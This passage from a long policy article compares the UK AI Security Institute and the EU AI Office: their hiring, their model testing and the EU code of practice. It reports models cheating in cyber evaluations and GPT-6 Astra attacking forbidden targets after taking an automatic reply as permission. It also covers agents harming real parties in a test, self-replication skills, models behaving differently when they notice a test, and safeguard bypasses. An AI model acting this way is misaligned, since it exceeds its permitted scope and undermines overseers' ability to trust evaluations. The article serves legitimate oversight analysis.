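
AISI can recruit outside some of the civil service's usual limits. Most of its offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of an ordinary civil service salary and a "technical allowance". At the most senior level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The job advertised in August 2026 is outside the usual pay framework for government digital specialists. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, told Transformer that the government set the institute up to act like "great startups within government".

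The start-up comparison has limits. Applicants for that job send a CV and a cover note, complete a take-home test and have four interviews, and then need security clearance. AISI may be able to hire people of any nationality, but applicants for clearance should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. Clearance can therefore be a bigger obstacle for a British researcher returning from San Francisco than for a French researcher who has lived in London for five years.

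The AI Office has less freedom in hiring. Its staff must be EU citizens, and its recruiters face pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that he doubted any written rule required this balance and attributed the pressure to an unspoken political wish. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European technology think tank, said that there are few European AI experts and that many of them prefer the United States, or cities such as London and Paris, to Brussels.

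Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute. His institute campaigns for stronger AI safety rules and funds the publisher of Transformer, as Transformer discloses. But the Office's vacancies support his complaint. Applications for its lead scientific adviser, who is to evaluate general-purpose models, closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in autumn 2025. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had the job by the start of August 2026, according to Politis.

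The Office also had no head of its safety unit in autumn 2025, more than a year after it opened. Neither Politis nor Pisonero Hernández mentions whether the Commission has filled that post. AISI also lacked a permanent director for a time. Adam Beaumont, previously the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, served as interim director. The two directors who wrote to Burnham in November 2026 have since replaced him.

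The AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025. At Transformer's exchange rate, AISI's range in 2026 is roughly $88,000 to $196,000. EU officials pay very little tax on their salaries, so the difference in take-home pay is smaller than it looks, especially at the higher salaries. Both bodies pay far less than the leading AI companies, where technical staff can easily earn more than a million dollars a year.

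Both AISI and the AI Office have hired people who could work at frontier AI developers. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. The AI Office's safety unit recruited Simon Möller from Google and Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND.

Each body has also hired from the other. Friederike Grosse-Holz moved from AISI to the Office's safety unit, and at least two people went the other way in 2025, according to public LinkedIn profiles that Transformer checked. These moves are too few to show a trend, but they suggest that the two bodies are competing for the same specialists. A departure affects a unit of about 40 more than an institute of 250.

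### Staff per developer

One way to compare the two bodies is by the number of specialists each has per developer it deals with. The AI Office's safety unit has a little over 40 staff. The number of developers that received the Office's safety questions in August 2026 is less certain, because Forkast describes two sets of questions, one on safety and security and one on copyright and transparency, but gives no separate count for either. The Office has about four safety staff per developer if ten received the safety questions, and about eight if only five did.

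AISI has about 100 technical staff, or about 33 for each of the three companies that have signed memorandums. It also tests models whose developers have published the weights, which it can do without anyone's permission. If those bring the number of developers to ten, AISI has about ten technical staff for each.

If the Office asked ten developers about safety, AISI has between two and eight times as many specialists per developer as the Office. The range is wide because it depends on which staff are counted. It is also uncertain because AISI counts technical staff, while Virkkunen counted people with technical backgrounds, who might spend their time drafting legal decisions, and said only that they were the majority of the unit. If 25 of the safety unit's staff do technical work, the Office has two or three for each of the ten developers.

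The ratio also doesn't account for differences in how the two bodies work. AISI's staff have to do their own testing because they can't make anyone else do it, whereas the AI Office can make a developer do much of the work. A four-page letter from two officials might oblige a company to assign ten engineers to the answer for a month, and those engineers don't appear in the Commission's headcount. The headcount also leaves out any outside experts and the staff of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission's officials.

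But officials gain little from the power to demand answers if they can't judge them. Suppose a company replies with 300 pages of test results and claims that its model cannot plan a cyberattack without help. A specialist who has run such tests might see that the company gave the model too little time, or no tools. Someone without that experience would probably have to take the company's word for it. Four specialists per developer may be enough to catch such flaws if the developers reply at different times, but the developers were all answering in the same few weeks of autumn 2026.

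### How far money and staff translate into leverage

Staff numbers limit what a body can do. If evaluating a model took ten people three months, the safety unit could complete about 16 evaluations a year, provided its 40 staff did nothing else. Developers can make the same estimate, and a company that expects the Office, whatever its legal powers, to have no time for its model has less reason to fear an evaluation.

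It is much harder to argue in the other direction, from a large staff to changes in what developers do. AISI could double its red team and find twice as many ways round a model's safeguards, and the developer would still decide which of them to fix. Bigger budgets don't necessarily follow success either. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government announced the £120 million after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused security incidents during testing. The article adds that the announcement came two days after governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Ministers seem to have paid for more testing because they were worried, so we can infer little from the new money about whether earlier testing had changed anything.

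The industry body techUK had asked the government to give AISI more money, and it called the £120 million "a welcome win". Companies might want a well-funded AISI because its staff find faults that the companies miss, which would give it modest influence. They might equally prefer a bigger research institute to a regulator. techUK itself said that AISI brings Britain expertise and credibility abroad, which fits either motive.

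The 40 posts due in Brussels in 2027 may give some indication of how much staffing limits the AI Office. If the new people arrive and the Commission then starts evaluating models, or sends more pointed questions that lead developers to fix problems, staff shortages were probably holding it back. If little changes, the obstacle is more likely to be political. The effect of the new staff will be hard to isolate, because the Office will also be more experienced by then and may be in the middle of formal proceedings against two of the largest developers.

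## What each body's model tests have found

AISI has tested more than 30 AI systems since November 2023 and has published extensive results, many about hacking. By early December 2026, the AI Office had published no model tests. AISI's results show what models can do and where their safeguards fail, but outsiders can rarely confirm that a developer acted on them.

### How AISI tests a model

AISI's staff can test a model once its developer lets them send it questions, sometimes before release. They often work with some of its safeguards switched off to find out what the model can do. The result is then an estimate of what an attacker could get from the model after defeating those safeguards, which may be far more than an ordinary customer could get.

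According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, many of its cyber tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI sorts these into four levels, the hardest of which requires the skills of someone with at least ten years in the field. A cyber range is more demanding because the model must complete a long, multi-step attack on a simulated computer network. In biology and chemistry, AISI asks models open-ended questions, has them write laboratory instructions, and runs studies that compare novices who use a model with novices who don't.

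AISI limits the compute for each attempt, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. It has used a limit of 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time on its narrow cyber tasks, and has allowed up to 100 million on the ranges. The model also gets a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and use tools.

Models rarely attempt a task the same way twice, so AISI usually repeats each task ten times. It averages the success rates across tasks and estimates the standard error of that average by dividing the standard deviation of the rates by the square root of the number of tasks. If 25 tasks had success rates with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the standard error would be 8 points, and a 5-point gap between two models would be weak evidence that one was better.

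Another common statistic, which AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* calls the main one in its pre-deployment tests, is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. A model that solves a task in three out of ten attempts scores 30% on it by the averaging method but counts as having solved it by this one. The average is more useful to someone who wants a reliable tool, while the at-least-once figure matters more to an attacker who can try ten times.

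AISI also compares models with human experts. Those with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on biology questions and 48% on chemistry questions. AISI measures cyber tasks by how long they take people. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, it timed human experts on more than a third of its narrow tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. A claim that a model can do "two-hour tasks" therefore depends partly on estimates of how long people would take.

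Finally, the testers read the transcripts, the records of what the model did, because a pass rate doesn't show how the model passed. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a pass may reflect a shortcut rather than the skill the task was meant to measure.

AISI gives away much of the software behind these tests. It released Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, in April 2024, and a collection of ready-made tests that November. Later releases include a toolkit for isolating AI agents during tests, ControlArena for experiments on controlling agents, Transect for following what an agent did, and optstop, which stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough. AISI says governments, companies and academics use some of these tools. If a frontier developer ran its own tests on Inspect, AISI would have shaped how the company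 measures its models, but this influence would be mild because the company would still decide what to do about the scores.

AISI does not publish everything it finds. It withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse, and The New York Times reported that it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Its posts on individual models name them, but the *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results without naming models or developers. This anonymity may make companies more willing to cooperate, but it also prevents readers from checking whether a particular company fixed a particular fault.

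### What models did in the hacking tests

AISI's best-known test is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

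| Published | Model | Simulated network | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
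| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | every completed run |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The newer Mythos version's better score on The Last Ones, 6 successes in 10 attempts compared with 3 in 10 for the earlier version, could be luck. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence intervals for the underlying success rates overlap, at about 7% to 65% for the earlier version and 26% to 88% for the newer one. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, a range that imitates industrial control systems, is better evidence of improvement because the earlier version had never finished it. Both versions had the same name, so a test of one version can go out of date before the developer announces anything new.

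The networks in the first two ranges were also easy targets because they had no defenders and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had a way in, but that it was not known whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI promised harder ranges.

Zero Energy, an AISI cyber range, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the defences. AISI left no deliberate weaknesses and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got through on the first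 attempt. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. The models' safeguards were off, no human or AI team was responding to alerts, and AISI had disabled one of Windows' security features for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected systems sooner than AISI intended. However, AISI believes a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results, according to Help Net Security. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the results as proof that AI can break into any hardened organisation, but added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated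 one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Twelve median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 in total, a trivial sum for an institute with £60 million a year, but the network took five months of specialists' work to build. If models now defeat each new range as soon as AISI tests them on it, the institute will probably run short of good tests before it runs short of money for computing.

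### Cheap tests and missing skills

In July 2026 AISI warned that its standard method had been understating what models can do. Its researchers had run the same tasks with increasingly large token budgets instead of a single one. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the narrow cyber tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, four times the usual limit. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million.

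A fixed token limit understates a model's ability on the hardest tasks first, because the compute a model needs rises with the time a person would take. A model with a small budget has enough for a ten-minute task but runs out partway through a ten-hour one, and the tester records a failure whether the model ran out of tokens or lacked the ability. AISI expresses its results as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

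The 14-hour figure is shaky. The longest task in AISI's narrow suite in May would take a human 12 hours, so the estimate seems to extend beyond anything the models had attempted. Only six tasks would take eight hours or more. It is clearer which way the estimate is off than by how much.

The budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. In February 2026 AISI estimated that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from the eight months it estimated in November 2025. For models released in the year before the July briefing, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A horizon that seemed to double every five months at the smaller budget would double roughly every three at the larger one.

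Extra compute helped models most on tasks where they could check their own work, for instance by running code. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI now tests at several budgets. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". This matters to a regulator too, because a company could truthfully report a low score from a test that stopped too early.

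### What a model does without permission

The results so far show what a model can do when testers tell it to. In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would stay within its instructions. In a simulation, AISI gave models a security job with a limited set of permitted targets and watched for supply-chain attacks, which plant harmful code in software that other people rely on. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack on a forbidden target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked forbidden targets after AISI made the limits explicit.

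The model often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The older models never asked. It is unclear whether asking and then going ahead is better or worse than not asking, but the behaviour suggests that requiring models to seek approval would do little good unless a person answered.

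The main weakness of the test is that the model may have noticed that its surroundings were fake. It could have behaved worse because nothing seemed to be at stake, or better because it suspected a test. AISI's staff think the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, and they have some reason to. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that agents in a routine AISI cyber test on the open internet in July 2026 acted against real people and organisations. For the September test, AISI had switched off OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse, which are designed to block such behaviour, so the product might not show the fault that AISI reported in the model.

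### Biology and signs of evasion

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers systems released up to October 2025, so its scores now underestimate the frontier. By then the best models scored up to 60% higher than experts on AISI's biology questions. In another study, people without a scientific background wrote instructions for a virology experiment, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times higher with the model (margin of error 2.8 to 7.9). If one in five people in the internet group had succeeded, that would mean slightly more than half of the model group did. Writing instructions is easier than carrying them out, but AISI says that novices in its internal studies also succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

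AISI also looked for skills that would help a model escape human control. On 11 simplified tasks related to a model copying itself to other computers, the success rate rose from under 5% for the best model of early 2023 to over 60% for two models by summer 2025. The models did better at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at later ones.

All these scores would be unreliable if a model deliberately did badly. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 test transcripts for reasoning about deliberately doing badly and found none, though in a few cases a model noticed that it was in a test and acted differently. The monitor could only catch a model that wrote down its intention.

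### Faults that developers fixed

AISI's safeguard tests come closest to showing leverage, because a broken safeguard gives the developer a specific flaw to fix. AISI has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested, using methods that work across many kinds of harmful request, though the effort needed has varied widely. An expert took ten minutes to defeat one system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of another system released six months later.

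That gain is consistent with outside testing making companies improve, but doesn't prove that it does. AISI attributes the progress to additional layers of protection at several companies, including more effort to find and quickly fix such faults, and does not separate its own contribution from the companies'. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. Safeguards seem to depend mostly on how much work a company puts into them, which an outside body could influence.

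The best-documented case of a repair dates from September 2025, when both sides published accounts. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI says that its work with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), led to stronger safeguards in widely used products. It describes joint attacks on its protections against biological misuse and quick exchanges to fix the faults that testers found. AISI published its own account of working with OpenAI and Anthropic the next day. Unlike in many other cases, the developer names the outside body and describes a repair.

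AISI deserves only part of the credit, however. OpenAI praises AISI and CAISI together, and CAISI found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI describes in detail. OpenAI also had an interest in presenting voluntary testing as a success while the British government was still promising a law.

AISI's staff and the British government provide the other accounts. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that AISI's red team had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. Davies said that companies "actually strengthen their system with us", but the article describes no specific change that OpenAI made. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* similarly claims that AISI helps companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems are in wide use. The government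 funds the institute, so its claim is weaker evidence than a developer's admission that its product had a fault.

OpenAI's response to the Zero Energy results was more guarded. The company said that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the released model had stricter safeguards and extra checks on anyone who wanted wider access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report. It did not credit AISI with those measures. The model had been on sale for two weeks when AISI published, so the publication cannot have affected the release, though AISI may have warned the company privately. The findings reached Burnham before he called for a line in the sand on 30 November. On the public evidence, AISI's hardest test has more clearly influenced the British government than OpenAI, whose models passed it.

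Developers may be unable to repair the safeguards on models with published weights, because anyone who has downloaded a model can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. AISI found in July 2026 that two such Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Repairing a closed model's safeguards may therefore help for only a few months before people can get similar abilities from an open-weight model.

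### Preparations in Brussels

The AI Office's public record consists mainly of preparations for testing. The nearest thing to a result is a joint exercise that an international network of institutes reported in July 2025. The Commission, Britain, Singapore, Japan and others tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber attacks, with AISI leading the cyber part. The participants focused more on working out how to test agents than on how the models scored. The Office may have tried out models privately since then, because anyone can question a public chatbot or download published weights, but no finding has led to a public demand for a change.

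According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, the Office announced a six-part tender worth €9.08 million for specialist help from contractors. Five parts cover particular dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and broader risks to society. Under the tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the contractors would hold workshops with the Office on how harm might occur and what thresholds to set, then build tests that stay private to the Commission. Privacy matters because a developer with the questions could train its model to pass.

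FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, leads the group working on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It expects the work to take three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Its partners include SaferAI and GovAI, as well as SecureBio, which will build the biological tests. SecureBio (2026) announced its selection in February 2026 and had already won a similar contract from CAISI. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, works on the broader risks to society, according to its announcement, *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office*.

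The €9.08 million comes to about €3 million a year over three years for all six parts. AISI also buys tests. Contracts Finder (2025) lists a £2.3 million contract (about €2.6 million) to run a fund for outside evaluations for little more than five months from October 2024. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* records a further contract in July 2025, which drew 18 bids. AISI's contractors add to tests that its staff already run, whereas the Office needs contractors to create its first set.

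The Office will also need somewhere to run the tests, and in September 2026 the Commission said it was building secure test environments so that it could examine the most advanced models without relying on what companies told it. It said it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. The German trade news site etailment, citing the technology outlet Heise, reported that the Commission would not give details. The incidents of 2026 explain the caution, since a regulator would have trouble fining a company for letting an agent escape onto the internet if its own test had done the same.

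Meanwhile, the Commission is trying to influence how others test. In October 2026 Virkkunen said that the Office had sent its safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, along with guidance on how they should have outsiders evaluate those models. She said that assessing such models had become difficult and took expertise and time, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report.

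The guidance might achieve more in the short run than the Office's own tests. It could change a company's conduct without the Office testing anything, for example by leading a developer to give an outside evaluator three more weeks or a larger compute budget. The AI Office could also use AISI's finding about budgets by asking each company how many tokens its evaluators allowed and whether the model's score was still rising when they stopped. The companies' replies are confidential, so there is no public evidence yet that any of them has changed its testing as a result.

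## The EU code of practice and who has signed it

The AI Office has published no model tests, but most of the leading Western developers have signed the code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. By signing, they promised the Office that they would bring in outside testers, write down their safety rules and report accidents.

### Why a voluntary code exists beside a binding law

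For systemic-risk models, the AI Act doesn't specify how long testers should have, who is qualified to test, or how many days a company has to report an accident. For most products, the EU leaves such details to technical standards, which European standards bodies take years to write. No such standard existed for general-purpose models when the duties took effect in August 2025, so the code supplied these details instead.

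Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show in its own way that it does. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory could therefore keep all its commitments and still be fined, although the Commission would find such a fine awkward to defend because it and the AI Board have both confirmed that the code is adequate.

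The arrangement goes back to November 2023, late in the negotiations on the Act, when France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for the most general models and proposed that companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Negotiators kept the binding duties and added the codes. They also let the Commission write common rules if nobody produced an adequate code in time, so even a developer that disliked the idea had a reason to help write one.

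### How the text changed

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write the code. According to the European Commission, the process began in July 2024 and drew more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake led the three working groups that wrote the safety and security chapter. Samwald is an AI researcher in Vienna, Bengio is a Canadian AI pioneer, and Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament from the Netherlands.

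Developers had more access to the chairs than anyone else. The chairs held separate workshops with them, while most other participants met the chairs mainly in four plenary sessions where few could speak. There is a reasonable case for this, since only developers would have to follow the code and they know the technology best. But the extra access also gave them the best chance to argue for weaker rules.

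The first draft, published in November 2024, was 36 pages long, and the second, published a month later, was 66. The second draft added key performance indicators, which would have given the AI Office a way to measure whether developers kept each commitment. The third draft, published in March 2025, dropped them. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs explain that they made the reporting commitments more precise instead, and they tell readers not to expect the indicators in the final text.

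Twelve European digital associations called the third draft encouraging but still insufficient, and said its reporting requirements were too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from Germany's main industry federation, BDI, makes much the same complaint. By contrast, Küsters warned in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, written for the German think tank Centre for European Policy, that large American technology companies had influenced the draft and that the draft risked merely legitimising what they already did.

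The final safety chapter has 10 commitments and 40 pages, down from 16 and 61 in the third draft. Those numbers probably overstate the change, because drafters can merge commitments without losing their content. The final chapter keeps the duty to send the AI Office a detailed report on each model. The German digital association Bitkom found the result simpler than the early drafts and closer to the wording of the law, but still warned of a heavy bureaucratic burden (*EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter*, 2025).

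The rule on outside testing did get weaker. The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by bodies such as the AI Office and outside evaluators, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final text still requires outside testing, but it no longer names the AI Office as a tester and exempts some models and companies. The Future of Life Institute had lobbied for compulsory tests by independent experts, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025). The AI Office lost little, because Article 92 of the Act lets it evaluate models anyway.

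Outsiders can see what lobbyists asked for and how the code changed, but not which request caused which change. The chairs signed confidentiality declarations that last until July 2030, and until then they need the AI Office's written approval to describe the drafting in detail.

### What signatories promise

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter is for providers of systemic-risk models. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs said they wrote the safety and security chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They worried that the threshold of 10^25 computing operations would soon no longer match that small group.

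A signatory starts by writing a safety framework. The framework must set out the levels of risk that trigger new precautions, forecast when the company's models will reach the next level, and describe whether and how input from governments affects its decisions to go ahead with a model. The company reviews the framework at least once a year and logs what it changed and why.

The company then identifies each model's risks, which must include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also consider many others, such as loss of privacy and concentration of power, but decides for itself whether they count as systemic.

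For each of the four compulsory risks, the company defines *risk tiers*, which are measurable levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the one the model has reached. The company may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the risks are too high, it must add protections and reassess, and if necessary hold back or withdraw the model.

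This rule is strict, but it leaves a gap because each company sets its own tiers. Suppose two developers build equally capable models. One defines its top biology tier as "helps a novice make a known pathogen" and the other as "helps an expert design a new one". The first might have to stop while the second releases its model, and both could be following the code. The AI Office can challenge a tier as inappropriate, but it would need enough knowledge of biology to prove its case.

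The rules for testing are more exact. Testers should have a doctorate or comparable experience, and Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days suitable for most tests. The developer must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the criminals it is worried about could. Given AISI's finding about token budgets, a developer would struggle to defend its score on a hacking test that it stopped at 2.5 million tokens when an attacker could easily afford 50 million.

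Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as an older model that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. A company that finds nobody must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether to release the model. The evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the company. That doesn't seem to exclude a government institute, so a test by AISI might help a developer meet this commitment to the EU.

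After releasing a model, the company must give an adequate number of outside testers free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against testers who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings for no more than 30 business days.

The company has to protect its models against theft, including by its own staff and by the models themselves. The chapter defines one type of attacker as a group roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A model is exempt once anyone can download a more capable one. If the gap of four to seven months that AISI found between closed and downloadable models at cyber tasks holds for other skills, the requirement to protect a closed model could end within a year of its release, though by then a thief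 would have less reason to steal it.

Before releasing a model, the company writes a *model report* for the AI Office, which is far more detailed than a typical system card. It gives the justification for release and the conditions under which that justification would fail. It also includes all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, and describes the access that outside testers had. The company must also describe the techniques it plans to use to develop the model over the next six months. The public gets at most a summary, without commercially sensitive details.

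The remaining commitments cover responsibility for risk inside the company, record-keeping, and serious incidents. A company has two days to file a first incident report after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights.

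### One model's calendar

Suppose Halden, the invented developer, has signed the code. On 11 January 2027 it learns that a training run will pass 10^25 operations, and it wants to release the new model in the EU on 3 May. The dates below are not adjusted for public holidays.

| Date | What Halden has to do by then |
|---|---|
| 25 January 2027 | Notify the Commission of the model (the Act allows two weeks) |
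| 22 February | Approve its safety framework, updated for the new model (four weeks after notification) |
| 1 March | Give the AI Office the unredacted framework (five business days later) |
| 8 March | Start looking for outside testers, if it needs a 20-day public call and then 20 days of tests |
| 3 May | Release the model and send the model report |
| 3 November | Send an updated model report, if this is still one of its most capable models |
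| 3 May 2028 | Reassess the framework |

The March date is an estimate. The code gives the two periods of 20 business days as examples, not fixed deadlines, and the estimate leaves Halden no time to read the results before it decides on the release. A sensible company would begin in February. Halden might also get 15 more business days for the full report, until 24 May, if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. Halden would then have to send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for going ahead and anything about the model that changes the wider risks.

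If Halden gives the model new tools in July that materially change what it can do, Halden must reassess the risks and update the report before customers get the new version, rather than waiting until November.

Suppose Halden learns on Monday 6 September that its model has broken into a logistics company's network. The first report is due by Saturday 11 September, because the incident deadlines count calendar days. It must cover the harm, the victim, the chain of events and what Halden is doing about it. If Halden sends it on 10 September and the incident is still unresolved, an intermediate report is due by 8 October. If Halden resolves the incident on 15 October, the final report, with an analysis of the causes, is due by 14 December.

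### Who signed and who stayed out

Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign, on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect. By 9 September 2026, the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page had 21 names:

- AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Amazon, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs and Bria AI
- Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Google, IBM and LINAGORA
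- Microsoft, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, OpenAI, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER

The Commission lists xAI separately because it signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission's page gives no reason for the drop from 26 to 21 signatories, but companies can withdraw at any time. Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, the large companies Kroet named, are all still listed. Many of the others don't build systemic-risk models, so the safety chapter is optional for them. Perhaps seven of the 22 are at or near the frontier: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

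The signatories gave different reasons. Anthropic said in July 2025 that the code advanced principles it had long supported. Google signed reluctantly, warning that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development of AI and that parts of the code might expose trade secrets. xAI said it supported AI safety but thought other parts of the rules harmed innovation and the copyright provisions were an overreach. The company must still meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties by other means.

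Meta is the one large Western developer that publicly refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are also missing from the September 2026 list of signatories. Their absence isn't necessarily a refusal, since they may never have considered signing, and none of them seems to have given a public reason.

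Meta's argument is hard to assess in general terms. The Commission says the code creates no new obligations, but the Act never mentions six-month development plans or five random samples per test, and a company could reasonably see those as extra. The Commission can reply that companies don't have to provide them in that form, because they are free to prove compliance in other ways.

### What the Commission promises in return

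The European Commission will focus on checking whether signatories keep to the code, an approach it says will give them more predictability and less paperwork. Developers that haven't signed must report the measures they have taken and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. The Commission says they may also get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

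A company that refuses to sign the code may therefore have to measure itself against it anyway, so refusing does little to help a company that objects to the content. Refusing might still make sense for a company that objects to particular clauses and has a good alternative, or that expects to challenge the Commission in court.

For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office would also treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission may also count signatories' commitments in their favour if it fines them.

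It is too early to tell whether the AI Office treats signatories differently from other companies in practice. According to Mondaq, the Commission has not named the companies that received its first formal requests, so outsiders can't compare how many went to signatories and how many to others. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which both signed the whole code, have both had to answer requests from the AI Office for information about their agents' behaviour.

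### What a signature is worth

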